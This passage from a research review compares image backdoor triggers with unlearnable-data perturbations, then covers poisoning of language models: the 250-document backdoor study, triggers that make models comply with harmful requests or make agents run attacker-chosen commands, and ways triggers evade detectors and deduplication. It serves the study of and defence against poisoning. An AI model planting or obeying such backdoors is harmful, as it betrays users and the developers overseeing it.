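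The bottom three attacks vary their triggers but are no harder to catch than the top two, so varying the trigger isn't what defeats these detectors. Neural Cleanse caught more hidden-string models than blended ones. FeatuRE caught every WaNet and Input-Aware model but missed most of the hidden-string and blended ones. Triggers that differ in their pixels can still push the network's features in a common direction, and a search may then find one pattern that pushes them the same way.

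The Neural Cleanse column needs some caution because the method also flagged 12 clean models, seven of them on traffic signs. Pasini and colleagues used much smaller images than Li and colleagues, and had to adapt some of the older detectors' code.

MIST did best because it can compare a model before and after an update. For each class, it builds a histogram of the values inside one layer and measures how far the update shifts it. It then checks whether that shift is larger than in 15 simulated updates on clean data. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it does require an earlier version of the model that is known to be clean. A trainer who builds a model from scratch on scraped photographs has no such version. MIST's average accuracy also fell from 95% to 89% after an additional clean update, mostly because of false alarms.

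*DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for a trigger, assuming only that a backdoored model contains one with a high success rate. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) violates that assumption by deliberately making the trigger work less often, which weakens the signal that the search depends on but also makes the backdoor less reliable for the attacker. With WaNet, several classes looked suspicious even before this change, so the search had trouble identifying the target class.

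Another attack, in *DSBA* (2026), uses varying triggers against models that learn from unlabelled images. It evaded Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and it reduced the accuracy of Beatrix, a detector meant to handle varying triggers, to below 50% on two datasets. Beatrix had caught an older attack more than 96.9% of the time.

Few researchers test defences against such triggers, so it is hard to say how well defences in general handle them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 defence papers and found that most evaluations used simple visible patches. Few included imperceptible triggers, and almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence.

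### Can people see the trigger?

By 2022, several groups had already published backdoors they described as invisible. Yu and colleagues still listed imperceptibility that year as a difference between availability perturbations and backdoor triggers.

How invisible these triggers are depends on the measure. Li and colleagues say their hidden-string pictures look natural, but on ImageNet the largest change to a single pixel value averages 83 steps out of 255. That is about ten times the usual bound for availability perturbations, so the trigger that made "invisible" backdoors well known would not meet the standard applied to availability attacks. Li and colleagues' published image-quality scores correspond to a root-mean-square change of roughly 11 steps on ImageNet and 9 on faces, compared with 6 for Yu and colleagues' synthetic perturbations.

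Other triggers do pass it. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) write a fixed message into the last binary digit of the colour values. To store a 1, the attacker changes 120 to 121 but leaves 121 alone, so no value moves by more than one step. The method can use up to four digits per value, which raises the largest possible change to 15 steps. The message is the same in every image, but the changes depend on the digits already there. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests a trigger called BadCLIP that stays within 4/255, half the usual bound, though BadCLIP's attacker also controls part of the training.

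A trigger can also be both faint and the same in every image. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) optimise one subtle pattern for all images and report success rates of at least 90% with no more than 0.01% of the training data poisoned. In a training set the size of CIFAR-10, that would be at most five images.

An attacker does not have to vary the trigger to avoid detection, either. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed trigger on correctly labelled images and tests it against two defences from 2024. One tries to generate the trigger from the model, but the patterns it generated spread predictions almost evenly across the classes instead of concentrating them on one. The other flags a model if one class has an unusually large margin over the rest, with a p-value below 0.05, but it gave a p-value of 0.99.

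### Availability perturbations as triggers

A class-wise availability perturbation can act as a trigger when added to a test image, but error-minimising patterns do so reliably only if most of the training images carry them. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that their error-minimising method differs from a backdoor attack.

That conclusion holds at low poisoning rates but not at high ones. With 80% of the training images perturbed, a model typically still classifies most clean images correctly. If the pattern also controls its predictions about three quarters of the time, as in Huang and colleagues' test, the model has a backdoor by the usual definition, though one that requires an impractical amount of poisoning. Needing this much poisoning is unsurprising, because the labels are correct. Turner and colleagues also had little success when they put a trigger only on images that the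 network could already recognise.

Huang and colleagues also shaped their noise like a classic trigger, limiting each class's pattern to a small square pasted at a random place in each image. Clean test accuracy was 19.19% with squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, but 87.23% with squares of 8 by 8 pixels. A faint pattern therefore has to cover a fair amount of the image to lower accuracy sharply.

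The overlap could have an unwanted effect in face recognition. Suppose a woman adds the same pattern to all her photographs, and a company trains a model on them. The model may then fail to recognise her in a clean photograph but identify a stranger as her if the stranger's photograph carries the pattern. Results on other kinds of images suggest this, but none of these experiments used faces.

Perturbations that vary could probably also act as triggers, as long as they follow a rule. A network trained on autoregressive noise should classify a dog as "parrot" if someone adds fresh noise made with the "parrot" rule. Because the noise would be new each time, this would count as a sample-specific backdoor under Li and colleagues' definition. Conversely, an attacker who hid a string in every training image, using a different string for each class, would probably have made an availability attack.

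### Two reasons to vary a perturbation

Backdoor attackers vary the trigger so that a trainer who inspects the model or its inputs won't find a common pattern, while data owners vary the perturbation so that one leaked original doesn't expose everyone else's pictures. A method can achieve one goal without the other. The hidden string evaded six defences on faces, yet the trigger from a single face worked on almost all the others.

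Huang and colleagues mixed perturbations to see what would happen if different people used different noise, or if an owner replaced a set of patterns after someone exposed it. When they applied two sets of class-wise patterns at random, the model's accuracy was 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for one set. Stronger data augmentation raised these figures to 56.20% and 22.89%. Two sets therefore protected the images less well than one, especially when the trainer used stronger augmentation.

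Adding fresh random noise uᵢ to each image on top of one class-wise pattern δ worked better. Accuracy was 14.94%, or 30.40% with the stronger augmentation. A leaked pair then reveals δ + u₁, and if the trainer subtracts this from another image of the class, the result, ignoring clipping, is

$$x_i+\delta+u_i-(\delta+u_1)=x_i+u_i-u_1$$

The original pattern is gone, but every image now contains −u₁, which is also a random class-wise pattern and so a strong shortcut. The trainer would need to average several leaked pairs to remove it. The same trick would help a backdoor attacker much less, because the model would still learn δ, and a defence such as Neural Cleanse could still search for δ.

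A data owner can delete the surrogate model and the random seeds after uploading the pictures, but a backdoor attacker must keep the encoder and the string until the attack. Anyone who gets hold of both can use the backdoor.

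## Does the contrast hold for language models?

A language model learns to predict each token in a text, meaning a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In post-training, they fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A poisoner can target either stage.

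### Changing words instead of pixels

An image poisoner can raise a red value from 120 to 121, but there is nothing between one word and the next. Inside the model, each token w corresponds to a list of numbers e(w), and a poisoner can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. The poisoner can only publish words, though, so the replacement has to come from the vocabulary. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, describe an early method that replaces w with the token s that minimises

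$$\big(e(s)-e(w)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e(w)}\,\ell$$

This estimates how much the swap would change the loss. Suppose each list has two numbers, "film" is at (1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Swapping in "movie", at (1.2, 1.9), raises the loss by an estimated 0.12, while "soup", at (−3, 5), lowers it by an estimated 2.6. The method therefore picks "soup", a swap any reader would notice.

The 8/255 pixel bound has no direct counterpart in text. Researchers instead limit the number of edits, or require that the text keep its meaning and read naturally. Neither rule is as exact as a pixel bound, since adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

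### The 250-document study

A backdoor poisoner has more freedom with language models, because nobody reads most of the documents in a pretraining set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

The main test used a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. Only the trigger was the same in every document.

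They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice that amount. Each training set had between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens and contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

The measure of success was perplexity, which shows how hard a text of T tokens is to predict:

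$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

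The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. According to Anthropic's account of the study, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was at least as easy to poison.

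The study tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so 250 is not an exact threshold. The two largest models began producing the gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so slightly more than 100 might be enough for them.

### Why the number matters more than the share

In the one-step calculation for logistic regression, the model's response to a trigger depends on the share of samples that carry it, because one step averages over the whole dataset. Pretraining instead goes through the data about once, in batches. If a batch holds B documents, each poisoned document adds to the response in proportion to 1/B, however many batches there are. After m poisoned documents, the response is about

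$$\frac{\eta\,m\,\|t\|^2}{2B}$$

The size of the whole dataset no longer appears. This is only a sketch based on a linear model, but it fits Souly and colleagues' finding that attacks need more poisoned examples when the step size η is smaller.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data poisoned so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, which the sketch doesn't predict. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the trigger.

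Fine-tuning gave similar results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. With the language-switching trigger, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For m poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted the success rate S as

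$$S=\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{m}}$$

By this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80% success. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

The order of the examples also matters. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero, even though none of the clean data contained the trigger.

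Larger models may also need fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters needed fewer than those with 1.5 billion, but most settings had only one to three runs.

### Gibberish on demand and general damage

A denial-of-service backdoor is a backdoor whose chosen output is gibberish. It makes the model's output useless, as an availability attack does, but only when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the models in the main test still wrote normal text.

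A data owner could use a backdoor for protection. Anthropic points out that someone might put the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its content. This would protect the page when a model reads it, whereas unlearnable examples protect data during training.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study something closer to an availability attack. They corrupt a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measure how much the model's perplexity on clean text rises. Their poison is random, so this is not an availability attack in the strict sense. The relative rise follows a power law:

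$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}}-1\ \approx\ C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In a simple analysis, the poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, the damage then grows with ε², so a equals 2. In the experiments, however, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

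Halder and colleagues show how this could happen in a simplified regression problem where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose the probability of a value above u falls as u^(−q). Damage then scales as the amount of poison raised to the power q/(q+2) when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of data points, and 2 − 2/q when data points far outnumber dimensions. For q = 4, a tenth of the poison does about 1/5 of the damage in the first case and 1/32 in the second. They offer the link to real language models only as a hypothesis.

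General damage therefore fades as the poisoned share shrinks, while a simple backdoor can survive at a tiny share. This resembles the difference between the two attacks on images. But Halder and colleagues did not vary the number of poisoned documents separately from their share, so they did not test the comparison directly.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour that is easy to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

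The 250-document result also seems to lack an independent replication at a similar scale. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduced an earlier denial-of-service attack in a 1-billion-parameter model, but it poisoned 0.01% of the data and came out before the study by Souly and colleagues.

The best evidence on a harder behaviour comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

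With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned (about half a million documents), a rare-string trigger worked on the largest agent at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. Both figures come from single training runs. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The amount of poison needed clearly depends on the target behaviour, even though it may barely depend on the size of the dataset.

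The other trigger was a family of file paths containing a company's name, and it worked on 92.7% of prompts after post-training. Just after the first stage of post-training, it worked on 92.0% of prompts with paths that were absent from the poisoned documents and 92.2% of prompts with paths that were present. A text trigger can therefore be a general pattern instead of one exact string, much as an image trigger can be a rule for computing a pattern.

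Post-training weakened the language-switching backdoor in the 250-document study, although Hu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training. Souly and colleagues took models that had the backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. They did not post-train the gibberish models.

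### Making text unlearnable

Early methods for protecting text inserted or replaced words to create shortcuts for simple classification tasks. Li and colleagues' survey of unlearnable data describes one that extracts simple patterns from optimised texts, so that an owner can reuse them as with a class-wise perturbation. Open-ended questions have no fixed classes to attach a pattern to, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues, the older methods lowered a fine-tuned model's average score by less than three points.

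TextCloak, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, rewrites whole questions and leaves the answers unchanged. A language model produces several rewrites of a batch of questions, and a surrogate model is fine-tuned for one step on each rewritten batch. The language model gets a higher reward when that step makes the surrogate worse on clean questions, and a lower one when the rewrites change the meaning too much or read unnaturally.

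The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, the model that also served as the surrogate, in per cent.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on TextCloak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
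| MATH | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |

The average falls by 17.7 points, but about three quarters of that drop comes from the science and medical questions. On MATH, the trainer still gets more than three quarters of the benefit of clean data.

Some of the damage may have little to do with TextCloak's patterns. For the larger Qwen3-14B, TextCloak lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 55.6% to 16.5%, but adding five random tokens to the end of each question instead lowered it to 12.3%.

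The dilution results are also surprising. When only 20% of the training examples were protected and the rest were clean examples from a similar dataset, the science score still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%, whereas image classifiers lose little accuracy at that share. Perhaps a few bad examples can disrupt an ability the model already had before fine-tuning. But pretrained image networks usually resist availability attacks better than untrained ones, so this result needs an independent check.

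Zhao and colleagues report that the protection also withstands paraphrasing, lower-casing and the removal of punctuation, and that adversarial training helped the trainer most. They simulated a leak by mixing in clean copies of the protected questions, and with 80% clean copies the science score was still only 49.2%. However, a trainer who knew which copies were clean could train on those alone. The trainer could also match the clean copies with their protected versions and train a model to reverse the rewriting, a countermeasure that Zhao and colleagues do not list.

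It is unclear how much TextCloak's changes repeat across texts, because there is only one worked example, in which it adds the phrase "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem. But the same rewriter processes every text, so the rewrites may well share a pattern even when their wording differs.

### Filters and duplicate documents

Trainers often filter web text before using it, which can remove crude poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) presents a backdoor method whose poisoned texts are not designed to look natural, and reports that a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. A similar filter might catch documents full of random tokens. It would probably be less effective against the poison that Hu and colleagues wrote as ordinary prose, or against TextCloak, whose rewrites have a lower perplexity than the original texts (11.4 against 17.8).

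Trainers also remove duplicates. If an attacker repeated one poisoned document 250 times, removing exact copies would leave one. To find near-copies, a common method compares the sets of short token sequences, G₁ and G₂, in two documents:

$$J=\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

Identical documents score 1, and a trainer might remove one of any pair that scores above 0.8. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. If two of them shared only a five-token trigger, they would have in common one of their 3,351 distinct five-token sequences, for a score of about 0.0003. Deduplication should therefore remove copies of whole texts but keep documents that share only a short trigger.

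No published experiment seems to settle this. Souly and colleagues used a version of Pythia whose original training data had already been deduplicated, but they added the poisoned examples afterwards. A direct test would put repeated and varied poisoned documents through the same cleaning process before training.

Duplicate removal could also affect unlearnable text. A TextCloak rewrite stays close to its original, so a trainer who collects both might keep only one. The owner loses the protection if the trainer keeps the original, but benefits if the trainer keeps the rewrite, because the leaked original is then removed from the training data.
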